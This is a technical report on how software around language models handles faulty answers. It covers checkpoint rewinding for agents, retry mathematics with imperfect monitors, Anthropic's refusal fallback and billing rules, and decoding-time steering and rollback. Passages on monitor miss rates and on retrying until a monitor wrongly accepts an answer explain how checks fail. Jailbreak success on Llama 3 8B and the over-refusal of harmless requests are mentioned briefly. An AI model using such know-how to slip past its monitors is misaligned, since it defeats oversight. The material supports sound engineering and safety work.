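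In one run, an agent using GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library that reads astronomical images and then make a catalogue of image files, six of which were damaged on purpose as test cases. It repaired the library but ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. An agent that simply continued from there made new damaged files instead of recovering the originals, and met nine of the ten requirements. An agent that restarted from the beginning each time recovered the originals but lost its finished repairs, and had met eight requirements after 26 restarts. AgentRewind went back to just before the catalogue program ran, which kept the repairs and restored the originals. With a note about the wrong setting, the agent then met all ten requirements.

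MettleBench suits this approach because many of its tasks include steps that ordinary tools can't undo, and the agent gets reliable feedback when it fails. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark by other researchers. The system completed 83.1% of tasks there, compared with 78.7% for continuing and 70.8% for restarting with notes from earlier attempts. It also helped agents that were already stuck, completing 30% of 50 failed runs, compared with 8% when agents continued with a request to try something different.

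An operator could build something similar around a closed API, since the operator's own software stores the conversation and runs the tools. The main limit is what the software can undo. AgentRewind restores files in the working folder, but it does not undo network requests or changes in outside services. Rewinding also removes the record of these actions from the history, so the note has to mention them.

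### Editing around Claude's reasoning blocks

Some providers restrict which parts of the history an operator can edit. Claude returns its reasoning as encrypted blocks, and the wrapper sends them back with the next request so the model can use its earlier reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now returns an error if the system prompt, tools or messages before a block have changed since the model produced it.

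The rule covers every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers only accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. It also applies to customers who reach these models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. An operator with an older account can edit earlier text freely on Opus 5.5 and then run into errors after moving to Fable 5.2. The rule is meant to make distillation, the unauthorised use of a model's output to train a competing one, harder. Anthropic acknowledges that editing earlier text also has legitimate uses.

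In the travel conversation, each of the two answers would come with a reasoning block. Deleting the first answer changes the text before the second block, so the API would reject the request. It would also reject the request if the wrapper corrected "Sydney" in the first answer, cut the oldest messages, or replaced them with its own summary. Under the current rule, truncating from the error onward should still work because it removes both answers and their blocks. A rebuilt or fresh conversation should work because it contains no old blocks. Adding a truthful note at the end should work because it leaves everything before it unchanged, and so should rewinding to a checkpoint if the note comes after the restored text.

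If the wrapper has to edit earlier text, it can opt in to letting the API drop the affected reasoning blocks. The request then succeeds, and the response lists the missing blocks. The model continues without that reasoning and may use significantly more output tokens, so Anthropic recommends this only as a temporary measure. Losing the reasoning could help an operator who is removing an error, because a block that led to "Sydney" may contain the same mistake and the wrapper can't read the block to check.

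With Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the API also drops reasoning, without an error, when a conversation moves to an unrelated account. This affects operators who spread their traffic over several accounts, unless those accounts belong to the same parent organisation.

Anthropic offers replacements for two common edits, both in beta. Operators can add or remove tools during a conversation without changing earlier turns, and they can have Anthropic's servers summarise older turns while keeping the most recent ones word for word. This summarising, which Anthropic calls compaction, can run while the agent keeps working. Compaction is designed to shorten a conversation rather than correct it, so a summary of the travel conversation could still name Sydney as the capital. A wrapper that has detected the error should add the correction before compaction starts and check later answers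 for signs of the mistake.

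## What does calling the model again gain, and what does it cost?

After a wrapper stops an answer and cleans the history, it has to call the model again to get an answer it can show the user. The new call may avoid a fault that came from random sampling, but it takes more time and tokens, and the monitor may miss a fault in the new answer.

### Four kinds of second call

Suppose the monitor has stopped an answer that names Sydney as the capital of Australia. The wrapper can send the same request again, change the prompt, try another model, or ask a model to continue from the part that was still good.

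Sending the same request again works when the fault occurred by chance. With the probabilities used earlier, a second call has a 66.5% chance of returning Canberra. If the model outputs Sydney nearly every time, repetition achieves very little. Changing the prompt can help in that case because it changes the probabilities, but the wrapper needs some information about the fault, such as the correct city or the rule that the answer broke. Another model also has different probabilities, though it may well fail on the same prompts.

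Some faults can be fixed without another call. ai-2070's *L0*, an open-source wrapper library, repairs trailing commas and missing brackets in JSON, a common data format, by itself. When it does retry, it allows by default three attempts for faults in the output and six in total. Dropped connections count only toward the total. This distinction is sensible because a rejected answer, unlike a dropped connection, is evidence that the prompt is difficult.

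### Continuing an answer without prefill

If *x* is the conversation and *y* the partial answer, a model that continues from a prefill draws the next token from

*P*(next token | *x*, start of the model's turn, *y*)

Without prefill, it draws from

*P*(next token | *x*, user message containing *y* and the request, start of the model's turn)

The words of *y* are the same in both cases, but in the second the user's message quotes them. Even if the software always picked the most likely token, the two requests could produce different text.

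Atlassian's *Handling LLM API streaming errors*, last updated in May 2026, recommends this method for streams that break off. Its recovery prompt contains a notice that the model was interrupted, the original instruction and the text so far. Atlassian observed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically either continued the text or explained that the earlier output already fulfilled the instruction. In the second case, a wrapper that simply joined the two pieces would show the user a partial answer followed by a comment on it. Anthropic scheduled that model's retirement from its API for November 30, 2026, and newer models may behave differently.

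Gloo also tells developers to put the partial text in a user message, because some of the models available through its API don't accept a conversation that ends with the assistant's words. When a newer Claude model rejects a prefill, Anthropic's API returns an error message that the conversation must end with a user message. Gloo warns developers never to continue an answer that its content filter has stopped.

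Continuing a partial answer can still be cheaper than starting over. If 400 tokens of a 500-token answer are good, regenerating the whole answer with Claude Opus 5.5 would cost 1 cent, while sending the good part as input and generating the other 100 tokens would cost about 0.4 cents. These figures exclude the conversation, which the wrapper resends either way, and any hidden reasoning, which the model may have to redo. The wrapper should cut the partial text back to the last sentence the monitor approved, look for repeated words where the old and new text meet, and check the combined text.

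### Retrying until the monitor accepts

The simplest policy is to send the same request until an answer passes. Let *q* be the model's fault rate, *m* the monitor's miss rate and *f* its false-alarm rate. A call ends in one of four ways:

- The answer is faulty and passes, with probability *qm*.
- The answer is faulty and the monitor catches it, with probability *q*(1 − *m*).
- The answer is good and passes, with probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*).
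- The answer is good and the monitor rejects it, with probability (1 − *q*)*f*.

The probability that a call produces an accepted answer is therefore

*A* = *qm* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)

If the calls are independent, the chance that the first accepted answer comes on call *k* and is faulty is (1 − *A*)^(*k*−1) · *qm*. Adding this up over all *k* gives the faulty share of released answers:

faulty share = *qm* / *A*

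Each call succeeds with probability *A*, so the average number of calls is 1 / *A*. The table compares this policy with blocking after one failed attempt, for a monitor that misses 20% of faults and rejects 2% of good answers.

| Result of a request | *q* = 0.05, one attempt | *q* = 0.05, retry until accepted | *q* = 0.9, one attempt | *q* = 0.9, retry until accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 93.1% | 98.9% | 9.8% | 35.3% |
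| Faulty answer | 1.0% | 1.1% | 18.0% | 64.7% |
| No answer | 5.9% | 0% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Average calls | 1 | 1.06 | 1 | 3.6 |

At a 5% fault rate, retrying is well worthwhile because it gives nearly every blocked user a good answer with 6% more calls. At a 90% fault rate, retrying with the same monitor gives 65% of users a faulty answer, compared with 18% if the wrapper stops after one attempt.

Retrying after a rejected answer doesn't make an accepted answer more reliable, because the proportion of faulty answers among those released is the same as when the system returns no answer after a rejection. Retrying replaces the "no answer" cases with more answers, with the same proportion of faulty ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a faulty answer is than no answer.

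A limit of *K* calls gives results between the two. The wrapper releases an answer with probability 1 − (1 − *A*)^*K*, and the share of released answers that are good stays the same. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the equivalent formula for drawing *K* answers at once and choosing at random among those that pass. With *q* = 0.9 and three calls, 40% of requests end in a faulty answer, 22% in a good one and 38% in none.

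Retrying mainly makes up for false alarms and for faults the monitor caught. Without a second attempt, a strict monitor can make a service worse. In one of Iyengar's tests, a coding agent fixed 32.5% of a set of real software issues with one attempt each. When a language model had to approve each fix before release, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the reviewing model rejected some correct fixes and the agent could not try again.

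Stopping failed calls early uses fewer output tokens. At *q* = 0.9, an average of 2.6 attempts fail before one passes. If a full answer is 500 tokens, letting every attempt finish takes about 1,800 output tokens per request. Stopping each failed attempt after 100 tokens reduces this to about 760, provided that the provider stops the model when the wrapper disconnects. Each retry still starts from the first token, while a change inside decoding might redraw only the bad token.

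### Why an average fault rate can mislead

The formulas assume that every prompt has the same fault rate. But a measured average of 10% could mean that every prompt fails a tenth of the time, or that a tenth of the prompts always fail and the rest never do. With the same monitor, these two cases give identical results when each request gets one attempt, but different results when the operator retries.

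| | Every prompt fails 10% of the time | One prompt in ten always fails |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers released, one attempt | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Faulty answers released, up to three attempts | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| Faulty answers released, retry until accepted | 2.2% | 10.0% |
| No answer after three attempts | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| Average calls, retry until accepted | 1.11 | 1.42 |

In the second case, every accepted answer to a bad prompt is faulty. The wrapper keeps calling the model until the monitor wrongly accepts an answer, which takes five calls on average. Answers to good prompts mostly pass on the first attempt, so later attempts come almost entirely from bad prompts. Accepted answers are faulty 2.2% of the time on the first attempt, 48% on the second, and 97% on the third.

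Real applications usually lie between these extremes, but the same effect appears in practice. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses a formula equivalent to *qm* / *A* to argue that answers that pass only after many failures are more likely to be false passes. When human experts rechecked accepted answers to mathematics problems, false passes were more common on problems that had needed more attempts. Language models acting as judges underestimated how common false passes were.

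*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how variation between prompts slows the average improvement from repeated attempts. It uses records of repeated attempts on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests. For a problem with success rate *p*, the chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, which falls exponentially as *k* grows. The average over many problems can fall much more slowly, because a few problems with very low success rates remain unsolved after the rest are solved.

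For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance that *k* attempts all fail is

∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)^*k* d*p* = 1 / (*k* + 1)

If success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100% across problems, an expected 9.1% of problems remain unsolved after ten independent attempts. If every problem had the average success rate of 50%, only 0.1% would. The failure rate falls more slowly in the first case because the model almost never solves some of the problems. A model without such a group of nearly impossible cases doesn't show this slow decline. Llama 3 8B was an example in the harmful-request data, since attackers eventually got past its safeguards on every prompt.

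How much a model's answers vary between calls depends on the subject. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and a language model labelled the answers as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got answers with different labels. Some of these differences came from the labelling model rather than the model being tested.

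Copyright requests varied most. For 89% of the 112 in the set, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label. None of the 15 self-harm requests varied that much. When an answer complied with a harmful request, a second draft may well help if the request was for song lyrics, but for most prompts in the set it would probably lead to the same decision.

Running each test prompt more than once can show whether failures are spread evenly across prompts or concentrated in a few. If the average failure rate is 10%, two attempts at the same prompt both fail 1% of the time when all prompts are equally likely to fail, and 10% of the time when a tenth of them always fail. More repetitions show which prompts need a different wording, a different model or a human.

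### Retrying with an imperfect checker

Research on repeated attempts mostly concerns mathematics and code, where people can determine the right answer. Its "verifier" does the same job as a monitor, but a "positive" is an answer the verifier accepts. A false positive is therefore a wrong answer it accepts (a miss in this report), and a false negative is a right answer it rejects (a false alarm).

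*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, lists a language model that missed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. It also lists AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores mathematics answers, which missed 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The table applies the retry formulas to these figures, assuming the model being checked is wrong half the time on every prompt. The first row is for a judge picked at random from the eight in Iyengar's data, also on MATH-500.

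| Checker | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Faulty share of released answers | Average calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random judge, from Iyengar | 50.7% | 6.9% | 35% | 1.4 |
| Language-model verifier | 33.6% | 16.2% | 29% | 1.7 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 3% | 3.2 |

The strict checker needs about twice as many calls, but only 3% of the answers it releases are wrong. When faults are common, a low miss rate justifies many false alarms. The third row is probably optimistic, because researchers made the wrong answers in that test by altering correct ones, and natural mistakes may be harder to detect.

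Asking the checker again is less useful than it seems, because one plausible mistake tends to convince many judges. Iyengar found that a third of 11,015 wrong MATH-500 answers passed at least six of eight judges. Using the majority vote of nine judge calls instead of a single call lowered the false-alarm rate from 6.9% to 4.5% but raised the miss rate from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the success rate hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the majority vote raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points when the system had 64 answers to choose from.

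Extra votes make accepted answers less reliable if they increase the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. This happened on MATH-500 as a whole, where the factors were 1.052 for wrong answers and 1.026 for right ones. On GPQA, the factors were 0.75 and 1.07, so accepted answers became more reliable.

Iyengar's data also show that repeated attempts help less when problems vary in difficulty. Llama 3 8B solved problems from MATH, a larger mathematics set, 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts per problem would solve 96% of them. The figure calculated from the measured rate for each problem is 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

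A second model would have added little, because it tended to fail on the same problems as the first. The success rates of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B across the problems correlated at 0.80, and each model solved the same 38 problems less than 5% of the time. Splitting the attempts between the two raised success by 1.6 points, but would have raised it by 5 if their failures had been independent. These models are old and fairly small, but newer systems also share weaknesses. All 175 systems in a public record of results for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for coding agents, failed on the same 26 of its 500 software issues.

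Switching models can also change the monitor's miss rate. In a comparison of 17 models on programming tasks, 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B passed the basic tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but they are often harder to catch. The operator therefore has to measure the miss rate again after changing the model.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that a larger share of accepted programs was wrong for weaker models, because those models wrote more wrong programs to begin with. Even with unlimited retries, some weak models could not match one attempt by GPT-4o, because their accepted programs were not correct often enough.

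Stroebl and colleagues also gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one that passed. They assumed that calls were free, yet the best limit was often below 10 attempts, and sometimes zero. An intermediate limit, such as three or five, makes sense because the prompts that remain after several failures are mostly the hard ones, where answers that pass are more likely to be faulty. If every attempt added good and faulty answers in the same proportion, the best policy would be either to make no attempts or to never stop.

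Operators can use their own data to choose a limit. Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, uses several labelled answers to each test task to estimate how success and checker errors vary, then picks the models, the number of attempts and the amount of checking. On new tasks, its best versions came within 0.65 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as "use the strongest model", lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

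### Choosing the best of several answers

A wrapper can also use best-of-*n* selection, which requests *n* answers, scores them all, and releases the highest-scoring one. This always makes *n* calls, whereas retrying stops at the first answer that passes. But the calls can run at the same time, so the user waits only for the slowest one and the scoring. If every answer is bad, the method still returns one of them unless the wrapper also sets a minimum score.

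Selection changes how often each answer appears. The usual measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over released answers of log(new probability / old probability). It is zero if selection changes nothing. For best-of-*n*, researchers have often used the formula

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

To see where it comes from, rank all possible answers by score and let *u* be an answer's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. With one draw, *u* is spread evenly over that range. The highest of *n* draws has density *nu*^(*n*−1), so selection multiplies the probability at position *u* by that amount. The average of its logarithm is

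∫₀¹ *nu*^(*n*−1) · log(*nu*^(*n*−1)) d*u* = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

This assumes the model has so many possible answers that it almost never repeats one. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound. Their example has two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Best-of-*n* returns the bad one only if all *n* draws are bad, which has probability 1/2^*n*. The divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, but the formula gives 1.84 at *n* = 16 and grows without limit.

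The bound is reassuring if the operator mainly wants the model to keep its usual behaviour, because the divergence grows only slowly with *n*. The bound also limits how much selection can correct. An answer must appear among the *n* draws to be selected, so its probability can rise by a factor of at most *n*. If the only good answer appears once in a thousand calls, choosing the best of 16 answers will return it at most 1.6% of the time. Beirami and colleagues also proved that the selected answer beats a single new one at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time, which is 80% for four answers and 94% for 16.

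That comparison uses the scorer's ranking, so with many draws the result depends on whether the highest scores go to correct answers, which varies by subject. Iyengar tested a score that combines many judges and scoring models. Choosing the highest-scoring answer gave 86–93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81% when judges accepted or rejected each answer. On GPQA, choosing by the same score gave only about 43%, below the 46–49% from a single judge call.

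### The clean-restart theorem

Before a retry, the wrapper must decide whether to include the failed attempt in the next request. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, compares the two choices in a simple model. The first attempt succeeds with probability *p*₀. If the failed attempt stays in the history, every later attempt succeeds with a lower probability *p*₁. If the wrapper removes it, each new attempt succeeds with probability *p*₀ again. The attempts are otherwise independent, and the wrapper always detects whether one has succeeded.

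With a clean restart, all *K* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*₀)^*K*. With the old attempts left in, the first fails with probability 1 − *p*₀ and the other *K* − 1 with probability 1 − *p*₁ each. The success rates are therefore

clean = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)^*K*

contaminated = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(1 − *p*₁)^(*K*−1)

Subtracting the second from the first gives

clean − contaminated = (1 − *p*₀) · [(1 − *p*₁)^(*K*−1) − (1 − *p*₀)^(*K*−1)]

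Since *p*₁ is smaller than *p*₀, 1 − *p*₁ is larger than 1 − *p*₀, so the bracket is positive whenever *K* is at least 2, and the clean restart does better. Yang's theorem is correct, but the printed proof has *p*₁ > *p*₀ at this step, which contradicts the paper's own assumption, and concludes that the difference is negative.

Yang applies it to Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of SWE-bench Verified issues on the first attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts. Taking these attempts to share one history, Yang calculates *p*₁ = 0.113. The model then predicts

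clean = 1 − 0.239³ = 98.6%

contaminated = 1 − 0.239 × 0.887² = 81.2%

On these figures, clearing the history would solve 21% more issues with the same number of attempts. However, the close match to the real 81.2% is not evidence for the model, because Yang chose *p*₁ to produce that number.

Differences in difficulty between issues explain the results equally well. If the agent could solve 81.2% of the issues, each with probability 93.7% on every attempt, and could never solve the rest, it would solve 76.1% on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. This would happen even if old attempts did no harm and removing them gained nothing. Yang's own data also fit this explanation. The success rate of USEagent, which started fresh each time, rose from 33.2% with one attempt to 49.5% with five. If the attempts had been independent and all issues equally difficult, it would have reached 86.7%.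 Yang acknowledges that differences in difficulty cause this gap but does not include them in the model.

The 98.6% is therefore much too optimistic as a forecast for Verdent. The assumption that *p*₁ is below *p*₀ is more plausible, since the experiments on pruning found that a visible failed attempt often lowers accuracy. But they also found that a short note about the failure can help, which Yang's model leaves out. The theorem supports removing the failed work before a retry, but doesn't show how much this will help.

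### When the provider refuses

The provider's monitor sometimes stops an answer before the operator's does. Several recent Claude models run with safety classifiers that can decline a request before the first word or partway through the stream. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the stop reason "refusal" then arrives near the end of the stream, with details such as the policy category. When the model itself declines by writing that it can't help, the refusal arrives as ordinary text, so the wrapper has to detect it from the wording.

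After a classifier refusal, the wrapper must remove or reword the turn that caused it, or clear the history. Otherwise the refusals will continue. Sending the same request to the same model also usually fails, so this case is close to that of a prompt that always fails. Anthropic recommends using another model instead.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes three ways to retry a refused request on another model. Anthropic's servers can retry within the same call, its software library can retry on the operator's side, or the operator can write the retry code. The server-side option is in beta, and the operator can either accept Anthropic's recommended model for each category of refusal or name up to three others. Claude Haiku 5.5 has no server-side fallback. A request that asks the model to write out its hidden reasoning has no recommended fallback, and the operator should change the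 prompt instead.

Server-side fallback runs only after a safety refusal, not after a rate limit or server error on the first model. If the second model has reached its own rate limit, the wrapper receives the original refusal. After a successful fallback, the servers normally send later turns of that conversation straight to the second model for about an hour, which avoids repeated refusals from the first model.

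When the response is streamed, the second model continues from the text that has already arrived. A wrapper that makes its own retry can sometimes have the second model do the same, even though prefill is otherwise unavailable on newer models. According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, after some refusals the retry can end with the partial answer as an assistant message. The second model must be on a short list, which for Opus 5.5 contains Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. In all other cases, the wrapper should discard the partial text. None of this applies when the operator's own monitor stops an answer, because the provider has not refused the request.

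The charge for a refusal depends on when it comes and why. On September 24, 2026, Anthropic resumed charging for some refusals that come before any output, but only in categories where it measures few false alarms.

| Reason for the refusal | Charge if it comes before any output |
|---|---|
| Possible cyber harm | No |
| Possible biological harm | Yes |
| Help with building competing AI models | Yes |
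| Request for the model's hidden reasoning | Yes |
| Other usage-policy areas | No |

If a refusal comes partway through an answer, the operator pays for the input and the output so far, whatever the refusal's category. In a 40,000-token conversation on Opus 5.5 with nothing cached, a cyber or biological refusal after 500 tokens of output costs 17 cents. Before the first word, a cyber refusal is free and a biological one costs 16 cents. All of these refusals count toward the operator's rate limit, and the operator also pays for the call to the second model.

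The second model also has no cached copy of the conversation, and storing one costs more than reading one. Anthropic refunds the difference through a credit, which server-side fallback and the software library apply automatically. To get the credit, an operator who writes their own retry code has to send back a token from the refusal within five minutes. The retry must match the original request except for a few settings and any permitted continuation. Refusals from Haiku 5.5 don't come with a credit.

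If tools on Anthropic's servers ran before the refusal, the wrapper can use the credit only by continuing the partial answer, which avoids running the tools again. Some requests, such as those that require a particular output format, don't allow a continuation. For these, the wrapper has to give up the credit, and a retry repeats the tool calls and their charges. Anthropic advises reporting that cost or the error to the calling software instead of retrying silently.

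## What can a change inside decoding do that a wrapper cannot?

A retry discards the whole answer even if only one token was wrong. The software that runs the model can act on each token before adding it to the answer, and can also remove recent tokens and continue from an earlier point. This usually takes far less computation than a retry, but it doesn't always give a better answer.

### Blocking, shifting, steering and rolling back

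The software can block a token before the draw, as in the earlier example where it rules out Sydney. Each remaining token then has the probability

*p*(token) = *p*₀(token) / *Z*

where *p*₀ is the model's original probability and *Z* is the total probability of the tokens still allowed. With Sydney blocked, *Z* is 0.755. Blocking suits rules that a program can check one token at a time, such as the rules of a data format. It can correct a fact only if the software already knows which answer is wrong.

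Where no exact rule exists, the software can shift the logits instead. In contrastive decoding, a second model that is prone to the fault reads the same text, and the software subtracts its logits:

new logit = main model's logit − *α* · second model's logit

The number *α* sets the strength. Suppose the second model wrongly prefers Sydney.

| Token | Main logit | Second logit | *α* = 0 | *α* = 0.5 | *α* = 1 |
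|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2 | 1 | 66.5% | 69.1% | 66.5% |
| Sydney | 1 | 2 | 24.5% | 15.4% | 9.0% |
| Melbourne | 0 | 0 | 9.0% | 15.4% | 24.5% |

Subtraction makes Sydney less likely, as intended, but at full strength Melbourne takes its place. Melbourne gains because the second model gave it a low score, not because the main model gave it a high one. A real vocabulary has many thousands of unsuitable tokens that both models score low, and subtraction can make some of them look acceptable.

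Guided decoding shifts the choice with a score instead of a second model's logits. In the version that Si, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, the software ranks each candidate token by

log *p*(text so far) + *λ* · *h*(text so far and a short look ahead)

where *h* might be a safety score and *λ* sets how much it counts.

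Steering works further back, on the activations from which the model computes its logits. The software runs the model on examples of good and bad behaviour beforehand and subtracts the average activations of the second group from those of the first. While the model writes, it adds this difference to the activations of a chosen layer:

new activation = old activation + *α* · (average for good examples − average for bad examples)

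A related method reduces or removes unwanted directions in a model's activations. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, found the directions in the last layer that most affected the probability of toxic words. They replaced each activation *h* with *h* − *βPh*, where *Ph* is the part of *h* that lies along those directions. If *h* is (3, 4) and the unwanted direction is the first axis, *β* = 1 gives (0, 4) and *β* = 0.5 gives (1.5, 4). In 20-token continuations, the method lowered average toxicity by 38% in Mistral-7B and by 34% in a fine-tuned version.

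The software can also roll back by deleting the last few tokens, returning the model's stored computation to the point before them, and sampling again. It does this only when a monitor flags a problem, whereas the other three methods usually act on every token.

All of these methods need access that closed APIs don't give to operators. Si and colleagues classify changes to the prompt as the only training-free method that works on a model behind an API. They also compared the methods' running times, and the table gives the results for Llama 2 7B on a set of open-ended questions. The last column divides the time by answer length, because some methods made answers longer or shorter.

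| Method | What it changes | Time per answer | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 8.6 s | 27 ms |
| Safety system prompt | Input text | 8.5 s | 28 ms |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | Activations | 10.8 s | 27 ms |
| DoLa, which compares the model's own layers | Logits | 10.4 s | 44 ms |
| ROSE, which subtracts logits produced under a bad prompt | Logits | 19.3 s | 54 ms |

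Adding a steering vector takes almost no extra computation per token, while ROSE runs the model twice and takes twice as long. But steering can fail badly on a new model. One steering method for reducing bias raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on a bias test from 86.7% to 89.3%. With the same settings, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 72.6%, and its average score on open-ended questions fell from 7.5 to 1.0.

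The plain system prompt raised the share of harmful requests that Mistral 7B refused from 67.5% to 90.0%, while ROSE raised it only to 82.5%. But the prompt also made the model refuse 23% of a set of harmless requests, compared with 12% under ROSE and 9% with no intervention. An operator on a closed API can therefore get much of the safety benefit by changing the prompt, but the model will refuse more harmless requests.

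### Rolling back after an alarm

*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests a system that intervenes only after a monitor raises an alarm. The system hides the newest 40 tokens from the user and checks the text every 20 tokens. If the monitor finds harm, the system deletes the hidden tokens and writes new ones, making up to five attempts, while the user sees only a longer pause.

They ran Qwen2.5-7B on BeaverTails, a collection of questions about harmful subjects. A classifier counted the harmful answers, and GPT-4o compared the quality of each answer with that of its own answer. Without intervention, 12.28% of answers were harmful.

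| Method | Harmful answers | Preferred to GPT-4o's answer | Average wait, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding on every token | 6.55% | about 0% | not given |
| Rollback, then an ordinary redraw | 10.06% | 58.3% | 66 |
| Rollback, then contrastive decoding | 4.57% | 49.6% | 58 |
| Rollback, then self-criticism | 4.53% | 56.0% | 57 |

Contrastive decoding at full strength ruined the answers when applied to every token, as the Melbourne example would suggest. Applying it only to the text after an alarm preserved most of the quality and made the answers safer. The ordinary redraw had surprisingly little effect. The text before the deleted tokens was still there, and it probably led the model to produce a similar continuation.

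The self-criticism method is the most interesting for operators because it uses no logits. The system shows the model its own partial answer and asks for a short criticism beginning "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". It then replaces the deleted tokens with this criticism, and the model continues from there. Inserting only the opening phrase, without asking for criticism, lowered the harmful share to 6.09%. A wrapper could do all of this through an API that accepts prefill, but the newest closed models don't allow it to continue from a chosen prefix.

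Going further back lowered the harmful rate more than making extra attempts did. With a 20-token buffer, extra attempts stopped lowering the rate at about 4.5%. Larger buffers with one attempt brought it down to about 1% at an average wait of 120 tokens, though quality declined gradually. A wrapper that restarts goes back to the beginning, so it at least avoids keeping an opening that leads to harm.

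Rollback has given smaller gains on reasoning mistakes. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding* (Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model compressed to run on modest hardware. CUSUM (cumulative sum) is an old method of detecting a change by adding up small pieces of evidence.

The monitor scores overlapping windows of 64 tokens, using the log probabilities of the chosen tokens, the entropy, and repeated phrases. It then finds *q*, roughly the share of reference windows from the same part of an answer that scored at least as high. From *q* it calculates

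*e* = average of *γq*^(*γ*−1) over *γ* = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7

*S* = max(0, previous *S*) + log *e*

and raises the alarm when *S* reaches 11.43. A typical window, with *q* = 0.5, lowers the sum by 0.58. An unusual one, with *q* = 0.01, raises it by 1.69, so seven of these in a row trigger the alarm. They cover 256 tokens. The software then rolls back to a little before the point where the sum began to rise and draws again with a lower temperature and measures against repetition.

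On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 54.73% to 56.40% over three runs, with a 95% interval of 0.47 to 2.80 points for the gain. The method used 5.1% more tokens. Random interventions with the same repair gave 54.60%, but they happened less than half as often, so the comparison isn't exact. On Omni-MATH, a harder set, the method had no effect (16.67% before, 16.60% after). The monitor intervened in 22.6% of the MATH-500 answers and only 4.6% of the Omni-MATH ones. Ettifouri and colleagues suggest that the model mostly lacked the ability to solve the harder problems, and that redrawing can't fix this, but they did not test this explanation.

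In the first of the three runs, they also tested versions with parts removed. Rolling back without changing how the model continued gave 54.0%, slightly below the 55.2% with no intervention. This agrees with the weak result for ordinary redraws in CARE.

The same run included a method that any wrapper can use, which is to draw five complete answers and take the most common result. This scored 70.0%, compared with 56.2% for the monitor. It used 4.8 times as many tokens, but it was the much better method for an operator whose budget covers them.

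### Starting again or redrawing one token

How much a change inside decoding saves depends heavily on how often faults occur. Suppose a 500-token answer must obey a rule, and each token breaks it with probability *p* = 0.01 regardless of the text before it. If the software redraws only the bad token, each position takes 1/0.99 draws on average, and the whole answer takes 500/0.99 ≈ 505 draws.

A wrapper that stops at the first violation and starts again has to get all 500 tokens right in a row. Let *E*ₖ be the average number of tokens it takes to get *k* good ones in a row. The model first has to get *k* − 1 in a row and then draw one more token, which is bad with probability *p* and sends it back to the start:

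*E*ₖ = *E*ₖ₋₁ + 1 + *p* · *E*ₖ

Starting from *E*₀ = 0, this gives

*E*ₙ = [(1 − *p*)^(−*n*) − 1] / *p*

A 500-token output takes an average of about 15,100 generated tokens and 152 attempts. The table also includes an intermediate method, in which the wrapper keeps each complete 25-token sentence and regenerates only the faulty one.

| Chance that a token breaks the rule | Restart the answer | Repeat the sentence | Redraw the token |
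|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 513 | 501 | 500 |
| 0.001 | 649 | 507 | 501 |
| 0.01 | 15,100 | 571 | 505 |
| 0.02 | 1.2 million | 657 | 510 |

When faults are rare, restarting the whole output generates only slightly more tokens than redrawing the faulty token. At one fault per hundred tokens it generates 30 times as many, and at two it is impractical. Regenerating only the faulty sentence avoids almost all of that extra generation without access to logits. At *p* = 0.01 this would take about six extra calls, each of which resends the text so far. Prefill made this possible, so its withdrawal from the newest models may limit a wrapper more than the loss of log probabilities does. Quoting the good part in a new message can recover some of the saving if the model continues it faithfully.

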